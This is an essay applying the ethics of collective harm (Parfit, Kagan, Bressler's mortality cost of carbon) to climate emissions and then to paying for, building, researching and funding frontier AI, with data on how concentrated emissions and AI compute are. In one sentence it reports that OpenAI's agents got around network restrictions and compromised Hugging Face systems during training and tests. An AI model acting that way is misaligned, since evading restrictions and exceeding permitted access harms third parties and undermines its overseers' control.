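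Parfit's sum can also be confused with a cruder one that divides the total harm equally among everyone who took part. A case from the philosopher Donald Regan shows how that method can lead to terrible choices. A hundred miners are stuck in a flooding shaft, and saving them takes four rescuers. Four people are ready to go without you, and you could save ten other miners elsewhere on your own. If you join the four anyway, your equal share of the rescue is a fifth of a hundred, or twenty miners, which looks better than ten. But the four would have saved the hundred without you, and the ten die. The method fails because it ignores how many people live because of what you do.

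### Thresholds and expected harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that small contributions can matter because outcomes can change in steps. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but every twenty-fifth leads the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for each one sold.

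The same reasoning answers an example Sandberg uses to defend inefficacy. A return flight from Stockholm to Paris emits about 35 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and online calculators assign each passenger about 250 kilograms. Sandberg objects that the plane would fly without any one passenger, so each passenger has no real effect. But airlines adjust their schedules to demand. If an airline added one flight for every 140 extra bookings, each booking would have a 1 in 140 chance of adding 35 tonnes, or an expected 250 kilograms.

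Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, reject the appeal to expected harm. They argue that dangerous climate change is an emergent property, one that belongs to a whole but not to its parts. In their view, a single molecule of greenhouse gas does not increase climate harm, just as a single molecule of oil is not slimy. A blog post, *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), replies that the molecule should be considered as an addition to a great many others. It takes at least 275 water molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so adding the 275th makes ice possible, although no molecule is icy by itself. If a large amount of gas causes a flood and a small amount does not, somewhere between the two an extra molecule either causes the flood or makes it more likely. The reply seems right for physical events such as floods, but less clearly right for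 vague conditions such as baldness, where there may be no particular hair whose loss makes someone bald.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, calls the belief that one's own emissions are harmless "individual denialism". Cullity considers two ways this belief could be false. Harm may rise in steps, so that most emissions do nothing and a few trigger a storm or an epidemic. Or the weather may be so chaotic that a single drive can cause one storm and prevent another. Even then, driving does more harm than good on average, because dangerous weather becomes more common as carbon dioxide builds up. Cullity therefore thinks the moral question does not depend on which possibility is correct. Either way, the driver is like someone who dumps toxic waste where it will probably never reach the water supply but could poison many people if it did.

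How large is the expected harm? John Nolt (2011) estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions cause serious harm or death to about two people. Cullity objects that this figure rests on an assumption for which Nolt gives no argument, that the emissions of people now living will kill or seriously harm 4% of the world's population. He prefers to calculate expected harm (E) from the total harm caused by everyone's emissions during his lifetime (H) and his own proportion of those emissions (P):

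E = H × P

Cullity starts from an estimate of 300,000 climate deaths a year at 1 °C of warming and projects 540,000 a year at 1.8 °C, or 540 million over a thousand years. A person in a high-emitting country produces about one two-billionth of global emissions, so E is about a quarter of a death, along with some 290 cases of serious but non-fatal harm. Cullity's annual toll includes deaths from warming that predates this person, which raises the estimate. He still considers it a lower bound, mainly because the second degree of warming is likely to do more damage than the first.

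Nolt and Cullity both work from averages, which can mislead if harm rises faster than emissions. The effect of one more tonne depends on how steeply deaths rise with emissions when that tonne takes effect, and economists have since tried to estimate this directly.

### What one drive costs

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, added temperature-related deaths to a standard model of the climate and the economy to estimate how many more people would die by 2100 if somebody emitted one extra tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. His central estimate was 0.000226 deaths, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. A person who emits 16 tonnes a year, which is typical of high-emitting countries, therefore causes about 0.0036 expected deaths a year (16 ÷ 4,434).

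For a single drive, suppose that the car covers 60 miles and does 15 miles to the gallon:

- It burns 60 ÷ 15 = 4 gallons of petrol.
- At 8.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gallon, it emits 35.2 kilograms, or 0.0352 tonnes.
- The expected harm is 0.0352 ÷ 4,434 = 0.0000079 deaths, or about 1 in 126,000.

If each death cost the victim ten years of life, the drive would take about 40 minutes of life from strangers on average.

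These results depend heavily on how much the rest of the world emits. The 4,434-tonne figure assumes 4.1 °C of warming by 2100. In Bressler's model, there are about 100,000 extra deaths a year below 2 °C but more than four million a year at 4 °C, so an extra tonne is much deadlier in a hotter world. If governments eliminated emissions by 2050 and held warming to 2.4 °C, it would take 9,318 tonnes to cause one death, and the same drive would do less than half as much expected harm.

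A later working paper, *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025), used a newer model and counted deaths up to 2300. It estimated one death per 7,309 tonnes if people become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer, and one per 2,542 tonnes if they do not.

| Estimate | Tonnes per death | Expected deaths from 16 tonnes | Chance of a death from one drive |
|---|---|---|---|
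| 2021, 4.1 °C of warming | 4,434 | 0.0036 | 1 in 126,000 |
| 2021, 2.4 °C of warming | 9,318 | 0.0017 | 1 in 265,000 |
| 2025, vulnerability falls | 7,309 | 0.0022 | 1 in 208,000 |
| 2025, vulnerability stays the same | 2,542 | 0.0063 | 1 in 72,000 |

The central estimates differ by less than a factor of four, but the uncertainty within each is wider. Bressler's low estimate from 2021 is negative, meaning an extra tonne would save lives, presumably because milder winters would prevent more deaths than hotter summers would cause. But he leaves out deaths from floods, hunger, infectious disease and war. In late 2025, ProPublica and the Guardian used the 4,434-tonne figure to estimate that the Trump administration's climate policies could lead to as many as 1.3 million extra deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the method as "moral posturing" that ignored the uncertainties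 of long-term projection. These projections are uncertain, but a wide range around a positive central estimate does not justify using zero instead.

Even if the figures are roughly correct, the drive isn't necessarily wrong. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that if every tiny harm were forbidden, people would have to give up cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik reply that a harm can count against an act without making it wrong. Pinching someone's finger is wrong, even if it hurts for only a second, unless there is a good enough reason to do it. Cooking dinner is a good reason to emit a little carbon dioxide, but a joyride is a poor one, since a walk or a trip in an electric car would be nearly as much fun.

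Putting the harm in money makes this comparison easier but requires another moral choice. Bressler finds that 83% of the deaths would occur in low- and lower-middle-income countries. If lives count in proportion to national income, as in the US government's 2023 method, a tonne does $237 of damage and the drive about $8. If losses to poorer people instead count for more, because a dollar means more to them, the tonne does $3,567 of damage and the drive about $126. The choice matters because plenty of drivers would pay $8 for an afternoon's fun but few would pay $126.

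Avoiding the harm may also cost very little. Cullity cites prices of $10 to $15 a tonne for carbon offsets, which pay for someone else to reduce emissions or to remove carbon dioxide from the air. At those prices, the driver could offset the drive's emissions for about 50 cents. If cheap offsets work, which is far from certain, it is hard to defend leaving strangers exposed to the risk in order to save so little.

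### Budolfson's doubts about thresholds

Budolfson defends a principle that many people find natural: nobody has to make a sacrifice they know to be futile. He denies that the existence of climate thresholds makes the argument against driving succeed. If your emissions this week happened to push the climate past a tipping point, the rest of the world would have pushed it past the same point almost immediately without you. Staying at home would have delayed this by a fraction of a second at most.

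Budolfson has also questioned Kagan's reasoning about shops. Real shops keep spare stock and throw food away, so a customer's chance of triggering a new order may be much smaller than 1 in 25. This objection has some force against appeals to the expected effect of buying a plane seat or a chicken dinner, because that effect depends on how a business responds. It has less force against the Sunday drive, because the car emits greenhouse gases directly into the atmosphere.

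The objection about delay is harder to answer, but even a fraction of a second matters when the harm is so large. The world emits about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so emitting 16 tonnes less delays the build-up by about a seventieth of a second. In Bressler's high-emissions scenario, extra deaths reach 4.6 million a year by the end of the century, or one every seven seconds. Delaying the whole process by a seventieth of a second would therefore mean about 0.002 fewer deaths by 2100. This rough estimate is close to the 0.0036 that Bressler's model gives.

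A slightly cooler world can postpone a death by much more than a moment. If the day of a heatwave is very slightly cooler, a frail person on the edge of heatstroke may survive it and live for years. And if the world eventually stops emitting, total emissions will matter as well as their timing, because a slightly smaller total might never reach a threshold that a larger one would have crossed. Budolfson's argument is therefore persuasive about a single global tipping point that the world is about to pass, but most of the deaths in these estimates do not depend on one.

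His principle also requires the sacrifice to be large. Even if it excuses people who need a car to get to work, it gives little excuse to someone who could easily have gone for a walk instead.

### Helping without making a difference

Both sides of the dispute over thresholds tend to assume that a person has reason to act only if the act could make a difference. Julia Nefsky rejects this assumption. In a 2011 passage quoted by Vance, she writes that in some collective harms "no single act serves as a trigger", because the boundary between one outcome and the next is vague. If so, there may be no threshold for anyone to cross, and without one Kagan's calculation cannot be done.

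Her alternative, published in 2017, is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Parfit had imagined many people each pouring a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to an equal number of wounded men in a desert. One pint gives each man about a drop more, which he may not notice. Nefsky thinks pouring it in still helps. In her sense, an act helps if it plays a "non-superfluous causal role" in the outcome. Roughly, a pint can play that role as long as the men might still go thirsty partly because too few people gave water. Once the cart is full, another pint is superfluous.

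On Nefsky's account, people can help to limit warming by driving less, as long as the world could still fail to limit it because too few people cut back, which is plainly the case. But the account does not show how strong the reason to help is. If one pint leaves every man exactly as thirsty as before, it is unclear why anyone should give up even a small pleasure to provide it, or choose it over another good deed that would make a noticeable difference. Someone who appeals to expected harm can at least weigh the value of a drive against the harm it is expected to do.

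### Complicity

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), starts from a person's relation to a group. He uses the term "ethical solipsism" for judging people only by the difference each makes alone. One of his cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. Hardly any of them could have reduced the damage by staying on the ground. Kutz still holds them accountable for the destruction, because each intentionally did his part in a shared plan.

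Motorists have no shared plan like a bomber crew's. A Sunday driver is not trying to contribute to anything, and would be happy if everyone else stayed at home. Kutz recognises that environmental damage often lacks a common purpose, and he tries to extend his account by pointing to the way of life that drivers take part in. This argument is much less convincing. People in a car-dependent town take part in its way of life largely because they have no alternative, which is very different from joining a bombing mission. Complicity can explain the guilt of people who knowingly work together, such as the managers of a company that hides the damage its product does, but it cannot easily explain what is wrong with a drive in the country.

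### Fair shares

Christian Baatz (2014) asks whether people emit more than their fair share. If the world could safely emit another 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and divided this equally among eight billion people, each would get 50 tonnes. Someone who emitted 16 tonnes a year would use up this lifetime allowance in just over three years. For Baatz, the wrong lies in taking more than one is entitled to, as when a passenger avoids paying for a train that would have run anyway. He holds that people should reduce their emissions as far as one can reasonably ask of them, but he does not demand that everyone keep to a fair share at once, because many people depend on roads, heating systems and power stations that they did not choose.

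This approach judges a person's total emissions rather than each trip, so it provides no special objection to the Sunday drive. Someone well within the allowance can take a joyride without doing wrong, while someone far above it may do wrong even by making ordinary trips, if good alternatives exist.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong reject the appeal to fair shares. One difficulty is that no authority has allocated the shares, and people disagree about whether equal division would be fair to those who live in cold places or whose countries have emitted little so far. Another is that if exceeding one's share harmed nobody, objecting to it would be like objecting to someone who took too much of something nobody else could use. The atmosphere can absorb only so much before the damage becomes severe, so what one person takes does leave less for others. But that answer again relies on the effects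 of emissions, at least those of many people combined.

### Frivolous emissions

Vance defends a narrower principle, which condemns frivolous emissions even if they do no harm. He argues that joining in a harmful collective activity is wrong if the harm is severe, the participant intends or at least foresees it, and staying out would take little sacrifice. The exception is when something outweighs the reasons against joining in. He supports this with a new version of the car on the cliff. The people pushing want only light exercise, though they know that the person inside will die. A jogger sees that helping will make no difference and joins in, also for the exercise. The jogger neither intends the death nor affects it, but clearly does something wrong.

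Sinnott-Armstrong uses the example of a noisy airport to argue that such principles forbid too much. Vance responds with a version in which the noise will prevent a courier carrying a kidney for transplant from hearing an announcement, the patient will die as a result, and staff have handed out leaflets explaining the danger. He thinks it is wrong to talk loudly in that case, even if everyone else does. In an ordinary airport, where the gate change also appears on a screen, the harm is neither severe nor likely, so the duty to be quiet is weak.

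The jogger's behaviour may seem so shocking for reasons that do not apply to driving. The victim is a few feet away, and the jogger could be shouting at the others to stop. Sinnott-Armstrong's driver, by contrast, may spend the rest of the week campaigning for better climate laws. But campaigning does not seem to be enough to excuse the driving. A jogger who called the police while continuing to push would still be doing wrong, although less than one who did nothing to help. A more serious difficulty for Vance is deciding which sacrifices are small. He answers drivers who say they would be miserable without their joyrides by claiming that they have a duty to develop less polluting tastes, but he does not argue for that duty in detail.

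### Which replies need a real difference in outcome

By assumption, the victim will die whether or not the sixth person helps push the car, so the expected harm of joining in is zero. Someone who judged acts only by expected harm would have no objection to it. Parfit's sum gives no reason to object either, since one more push does not make the victim's death even slightly worse. Most people will still think joining in is wrong, which suggests that expected harm is not the only thing that can make a contribution wrong.

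Nefsky's account requires that the outcome still be open, though not that one person's restraint could change it. If the five will certainly push the car over, the sixth cannot help to save the victim by holding back. Kutz can still condemn the sixth person for joining a common effort to kill, and Vance can do so because the death is foreseeable and the sixth could walk away without sacrifice. The fair-shares view also doesn't require that one person make a difference, but it doesn't apply here because nobody is entitled to a share in a killing.

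Expected harm therefore applies beyond climate change only where one more contribution makes a harm larger or more likely. This is fairly certain for carbon dioxide, which mixes into the atmosphere whoever emits it, but less so where someone else would quickly replace a person who abstained. Fair shares apply only where there is something limited to divide, such as a carbon budget. Complicity applies only where people knowingly work together, so it may fit the staff of a single company better than the world's motorists. Vance's principle applies without a budget or a common plan, but only to severe, foreseeable harms that people could avoid contributing to without giving up much.

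## What do the arguments about personal emissions imply for people who use or build AI?

The carbon dioxide from a drive warms the planet whatever anyone does next, but paying for a chatbot adds to the risk from AI only if the company uses the money to build more capable systems sooner or less carefully. Employees, outside researchers and investors contribute in other ways, some of them much more direct, so the arguments about the Sunday drive apply differently to each group. The emissions from the electricity that AI uses are a separate question.

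### Paying users

A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue extended to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). One subscriber therefore provides about $1 in every $208 million of that revenue.

A tiny share of a very large harm can still be serious. If a year of the company's work adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction, the expected harm is about 8 million deaths, and the subscriber's share is 0.038 deaths (8 million ÷ 208 million). That is about ten times the expected harm of emitting 16 tonnes of carbon dioxide, on Bressler's central estimate. If this method were right, paying for a chatbot would be far worse than a year of driving, flying and heating a house.

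But a share of revenue is not a share of risk. The method makes the same mistake as counting equal shares in the rescue of the trapped miners, because it ignores what would happen if this one person stayed out. Cancelling a subscription reduces the risk only if several other things are true:

- The company ends up with less money. It also saves the cost of running the chatbot for that customer.
- It then spends less on development. Forlini reports that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which it could use instead.
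- Spending less makes development slower or safer. A company short of money might cut safety research first.
- Rivals do not make up the difference.

If each lost dollar reduced development spending by 10 cents, and rivals made up half of the lost progress, the expected harm would fall to a twentieth of the first figure, or 0.0019 deaths. Other guesses would bring it close to zero, or below zero if the customer's money would otherwise go to a more reckless company. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI revenue adds to development spending or how much lost progress rivals would make up, whereas scientists can estimate the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

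Like the spare stock in Budolfson's shops, OpenAI's savings can absorb a small change in demand, but not forever. The company expects to burn $45 billion this year, and at that rate $130 billion would last less than three years. Revenue also influences investors. Forlini suggests slow growth may be one reason OpenAI is struggling to raise another $20 billion, so a subscription may matter more as evidence of demand than as income.

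The other replies to the inefficacy argument give only modest support to a duty to cancel. Fair shares can't be calculated, because nobody has set a safe budget of AI risk to divide. Kutz's account of complicity fits poorly, since someone who wants help with a spreadsheet shares no plan with the company's researchers. Under Vance's principle, paying for joke pictures might be wrong if the user knows of a severe danger and would hardly miss the pictures. Paying is much less likely to be wrong for a translator who needs the same software to make a living.

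De Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, applies several of these arguments to a larger customer, a university that allows its students to use generative AI. The article concerns environmental damage, exploited workers and privacy, not catastrophe. De Fine Licht argues that a single university's effect is practically zero, because companies build general-purpose models whether or not that university uses them. This is not an adequate reply to Parfit, because a small part of a large harm can matter. The point that companies would build the models anyway is stronger, since one customer is very unlikely to determine whether a company trains its next model. De Fine Licht also argues that a university could hardly operate if it refused to take part in anything harmful, but thinks that universities acting together could put real pressure on AI companies.

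Boycotts are an attempt to apply that kind of pressure. A commenter on *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum post from early 2026, reported that more than 1.2 million people had joined a boycott called QuitGPT. If all of them had cancelled a $240 subscription, OpenAI would have lost $288 million a year, or less than 0.6% of its revenue in November, though many of them probably never paid. By comparison, that revenue was about $12.5 billion, or 20%, below the company's expectations, a shortfall that Forlini's report attributes partly to a disappointing new model.

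Customers who leave may also go to a rival. Commenters on the post asked whether Anthropic was any better than OpenAI. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion by the end of July, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. Someone who switched from OpenAI to Anthropic was still paying for frontier development, and at the company with more revenue. On Nefsky's account, a boycotter can help without making a difference, provided that the boycott could still succeed. A boycott is more likely to succeed if it demands something specific, such as outside inspection, than if it only moves money from one AI company to another.

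### Employees of frontier developers

Employees write the code and run the experiments that make models more capable. In a hypothetical team of 3,000, each researcher is 1/3,000 of the team, a share about 70,000 times the subscriber's share of revenue. If progress depended only on the team's labour and everyone contributed equally, losing one researcher for a year would delay that year's progress by about three hours. If it depended only on revenue, losing one subscriber would delay it by about 0.15 seconds. Losing a senior researcher whose ideas were worth those of ten colleagues would delay it by more than a day.

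A three-hour delay can matter when the stakes are this high. If the technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the delay would give the people now alive an expected total of about 270,000 extra years of life. But it would also delay benefits such as new medicines, and the company might hire somebody else. The expected harm also depends on what the researcher does, since some work makes models safer. Even so, one researcher's choices plausibly affect the risk far more than one customer's do.

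Complicity also applies more strongly. A frontier developer's staff knowingly contribute to a shared plan to build more powerful AI, although, unlike Kutz's bomber crews, they do not aim at destruction. Some also foresee a possible disaster. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another colleague who stayed, wrote that concern increases with seniority.

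Vance's principle would condemn their participation only if leaving required little sacrifice. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That equity could be worth a great deal of money, but losing it is a weaker excuse for staying if someone could easily find another well-paid job and believes everyone's life is at risk.

The case for staying, or even joining, usually depends on the good that one person can do. Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its AI, Claude, although he gives the technology a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says this is "not a decisive crux" for him, because his own work could be good even at a harmful company. Someone who judges acts by expected harm can accept this reasoning. It is harder to accept on Kutz's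 account, because there a person who joins a group's project shares some responsibility for what the group does, however useful their own part is.

Carlsmith's objections to his own choice include several ways a safety researcher might add to the danger. Hiring such people may win a company more public trust than it deserves. Equity may make them reluctant to support measures that would hurt its business, and colleagues may gradually change the researchers' views. He published his disagreements with Anthropic partly to limit the first effect, and intends to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on his noticing when his judgement has changed.

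An employee can also stay and try to change what the company does. Coxon urged researchers to call for different conditions rather than keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Staff have won before. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts how Google announced in June 2018, after an internal revolt, that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Dropping one contract is much easier for a company than slowing its main product, so the precedent is only partly encouraging.

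### Researchers whose methods others reuse

A scientist outside the AI companies can speed them all up at once. AI developers widely adopted FlashAttention, a method that a Stanford-led team published in 2022, which lets the same chips process long texts faster. If a new method made every developer's research 1% faster, it would bring a year's progress forward by more than three days, compared with three hours for the average employee in the example above. The scientist could not withdraw the method later if the companies became reckless.

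Most papers have no such effect, and the scientist may not know in advance which ones will. Kagan's reasoning about shops applies here, so a paper's expected harm should include the small chance that it has this effect, reduced by the chance that another team would soon have found the same thing. The calculation should also count the benefits of publishing, which may include safety methods and evidence that regulators can check.

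Safety research is not always an exception. Developers used human ratings of a model's answers to make its behaviour more acceptable, and the same technique made chatbots much easier to sell. In *Conclusion*, the closing manifesto of a book on AI ethics, Mühlhoff (2025) complains that academics who look for bugs and biases in AI systems provide a "welcome (free) service to the industry". But a fairer or more reliable product usually benefits its users. The complaint is strongest when fixing a flaw removes the last obstacle to releasing a system that the company should not have built.

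Complicity is a weak charge against most of these researchers, because they have not joined a developer's plan. It becomes stronger if a developer pays for the work and the researchers know what it is for. Vance's principle depends on foresight, so it applies more readily to someone who designs a faster way to train very large models than to a mathematician whose theorem turns out to be useful ten years later.

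### Investors

Investors pay for chips and staff before customers do, so they can make development faster than revenue alone would allow. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, as Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Someone who bought $10,000 of shares in that sale supplied about one eight-millionth of the money. Someone who bought the same shares from another investor a week later gave Anthropic nothing directly and only very slightly supported the price at which it could sell more.

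An investor's refusal to buy shares matters most when a company is struggling to sell them. If investors want more shares than are on offer, others will buy whatever one investor turns down. OpenAI's difficulty in raising $20 billion suggests that a large fund could sometimes make a real difference by declining to invest.

Money can also make it harder for AI developers to slow down later. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors "have priced speed, not risk". It cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. A developer that has promised such sums needs growth to pay for them, even if its leaders come to think the growth is dangerous.

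Vance's principle is therefore harder for investors to escape than for customers or staff. A wealthy investor who thinks a developer might cause a catastrophe can invest in something else, often at little cost. Kutz's account also applies to an investor who chooses the company, backs its plan and expects a share of the profit, but it hardly applies to a nurse whose pension fund holds shares in every large company in the market.

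### Does blaming users help the companies?

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that moralising personal AI use draws attention away from companies and governments. One of their examples is the chatbot that tells people to check its answers, which leaves users to do the verification while the answers still sound confident. They object to expecting restraint from individuals in place of regulation, redesign and compensation, though they do not excuse misuse and they value people who choose to abstain.

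A precedent from climate politics is the calculator that the oil company BP put online in 2004 so that people could work out their personal carbon footprint. BP's advertising encouraged them to think about reducing it. The results could be accurate, but critics object that the campaign directed attention to the customer who burned the petrol and away from the company that sold it, which is close to what Gardiner calls selective attention.

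A personal footprint for AI risk would be even more misleading than a personal carbon footprint. Drivers can count the litres of petrol they use, and driving less reduces emissions. But customers who used their chatbots more thoughtfully could not have prevented the events that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, during internal training and tests between May and July 2026.

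Still, Maitra and colleagues' argument is about the effects of blame, so it cannot show that paying for AI is innocent. It also rests partly on studies of climate debate in which talk of personal responsibility competed with talk of systemic responsibility for limited attention. The two may not compete in a boycott, where individuals act but the target is a company. In Meer's *Why I am not quitting ChatGPT*, a user who declined to join QuitGPT still credits it with making departure understandable as a political gesture. The user stays because, in their view, the main duty is not to "perform innocence" by leaving every compromised system.

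The opposing slogan is that everyone is responsible, but people mean different things by it. *It's Not the AI* (2025) mentions warnings of human extinction and concludes that the outcome depends on "each of us" and how we use AI. Maitra and colleagues have reason to fear this view. Marwala makes a better case in *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, an essay from October 2026. He observes that a handful of companies and governments have most of the influence over AI, while people everywhere live with the consequences. He wants workers, researchers and local communities to help set priorities and evaluate risks. This is a forward-looking responsibility to take part in governing AI, and it is compatible with placing most of the blame on developers.

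Public opinion is closer to Marwala's view than to the view that users should solve the problem. In a survey reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 48.9% of participants said that regulators should address potential harms from generative AI, 46.7% named AI companies, and only 11.6% named users. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also distinguished the people most vulnerable to AI risks from those who should prevent them. The study compares this with aviation, where passengers bear the risk of a crash but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent one. However, aviation has established institutions to enforce that duty, while the equivalent institutions for AI are new or missing.

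## How few actors create each risk, and how do their contributions combine?

The contrast between climate change's billions of contributors and AI's few leading companies depends on whether one counts countries, companies or people.

### Countries and companies behind the carbon

The Global Carbon Project, in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), projects that the world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, 0.4% less than last year. China emits 32% of the total. The United States emits 13%, India 8% and the European Union 6%, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Countries that each emitted less than 2% of the 2024 total together emitted 32.8% of it, slightly more than China, according to The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026). Yet each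 of their governments can argue that its own cuts would hardly matter.

These figures assign emissions to the country where the fuel is burned, whereas *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions* (Heede, 2013) assigns them to whoever sold the fuel. Using production records from as far back as 1854, Heede traced 63% of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 "carbon majors". These producers of oil, gas, coal and cement comprised 50 investor-owned companies, 31 state-owned companies and 9 nation states.

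The think tank InfluenceMap, which now maintains Heede's database, published figures for 2024 in January 2026. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, those 32 companies compare with 36 in 2023 and 38 five years ago, so production is becoming more concentrated. The five largest producers (Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom) are all state-controlled and account for 18% of emissions. The five largest investor-owned companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and BP, account for 5.5%.

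Private companies account for a larger share of past emissions than of current ones. Chevron and ExxonMobil alone produced almost 6% of fossil emissions since 1854. Private companies therefore bear more backward-looking responsibility than one would expect from their current output, but a plan to cut future emissions has to deal mainly with state-owned companies.

### Three ways to count the same tonne

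When a driver in Japan burns petrol made from Saudi oil, national statistics assign the carbon to Japan, the Carbon Majors database assigns it to Saudi Aramco, and an online footprint calculator assigns it to the driver. All three are correct, but adding them would count the same emissions three times.

The counting method can greatly change the emissions attributed to a company. InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* counts emissions from a company's own operations and from burning the fuel it sold. On that basis, Saudi Aramco was responsible for 1.7 billion tonnes in 2024, much of it from exports, according to The Guardian's *Half of world's CO2 emissions come from just 32 fossil fuel firms* (2026). That is nearly twice Japan's emissions.

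Counting emissions by producer reduces billions of contributors to a few dozen, which makes producer figures attractive to anyone who wants to claim damages. But these figures do not show how much carbon would stay in the ground if one producer closed, since its customers might buy from another. National figures also do not show how much of a country's emissions its government controls, since a government can tax petrol or shut a coal plant but cannot decide how far every citizen drives.

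### Companies behind frontier AI

For AI, the nearest equivalent to tonnes of carbon is computing power, because developers need a great deal of it to train and run the most capable models. It is an imperfect measure, since a careful developer and a reckless one may use the same number of chips. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much the five largest American developers had at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

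| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

There are at least five frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines frontier developers to include companies that have fewer chips but compete in capability, such as the leading Chinese labs, but its estimates do not yet cover them. Adding them would probably still bring the total closer to ten than to a hundred.

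The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI used 10 to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest goes to smaller language models, research in fields such as biology, and the systems that choose adverts and posts for social media feeds.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% and that their share has been falling, although that figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

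Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total AI computing power, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). The think tank CNAS finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power (*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, 2026). Somala and Bye expect Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026).

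| What is counted | Largest share | Five largest together | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide by country, 2024 | China, 32% | 60% | Roughly stable |
| Carbon dioxide by producer, 2024 | Saudi Aramco, about 4.5% | 18% | Rising |
| AI computing power by user, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 10–15% | Probably under half | Probably rising |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | 71% | Rising |

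Five countries account for a larger share of carbon emissions than five developers do of AI computing power, but the important difference is how each actor makes decisions. China's 32% of emissions comes from the choices of 1.4 billion people and many firms, which even a powerful government can redirect only slowly, whereas a company's board can cancel a training run within a day. The developers' share of total computing power also understates their influence on risks from the most capable models, because most of the remaining chips are used for other purposes.

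The developers' share of the world's computing power is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world total and keep growing a third faster than everyone else, which gives them about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Long before then, though, they might be unable to buy enough chips to keep growing that fast.

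Open-weight models reduce this concentration, so the number of actors is small only for the newest capabilities. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone with enough hardware run and modify it. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, so the American lead over China roughly indicates how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. According to *AI*, a newsletter post from November (Parekh, 2026), that lead has grown from between three and six months to nine. The post is weak evidence for a precise figure, but if it is about right, a dangerous ability that only a few companies have today could be available to thousands of people by next autumn.

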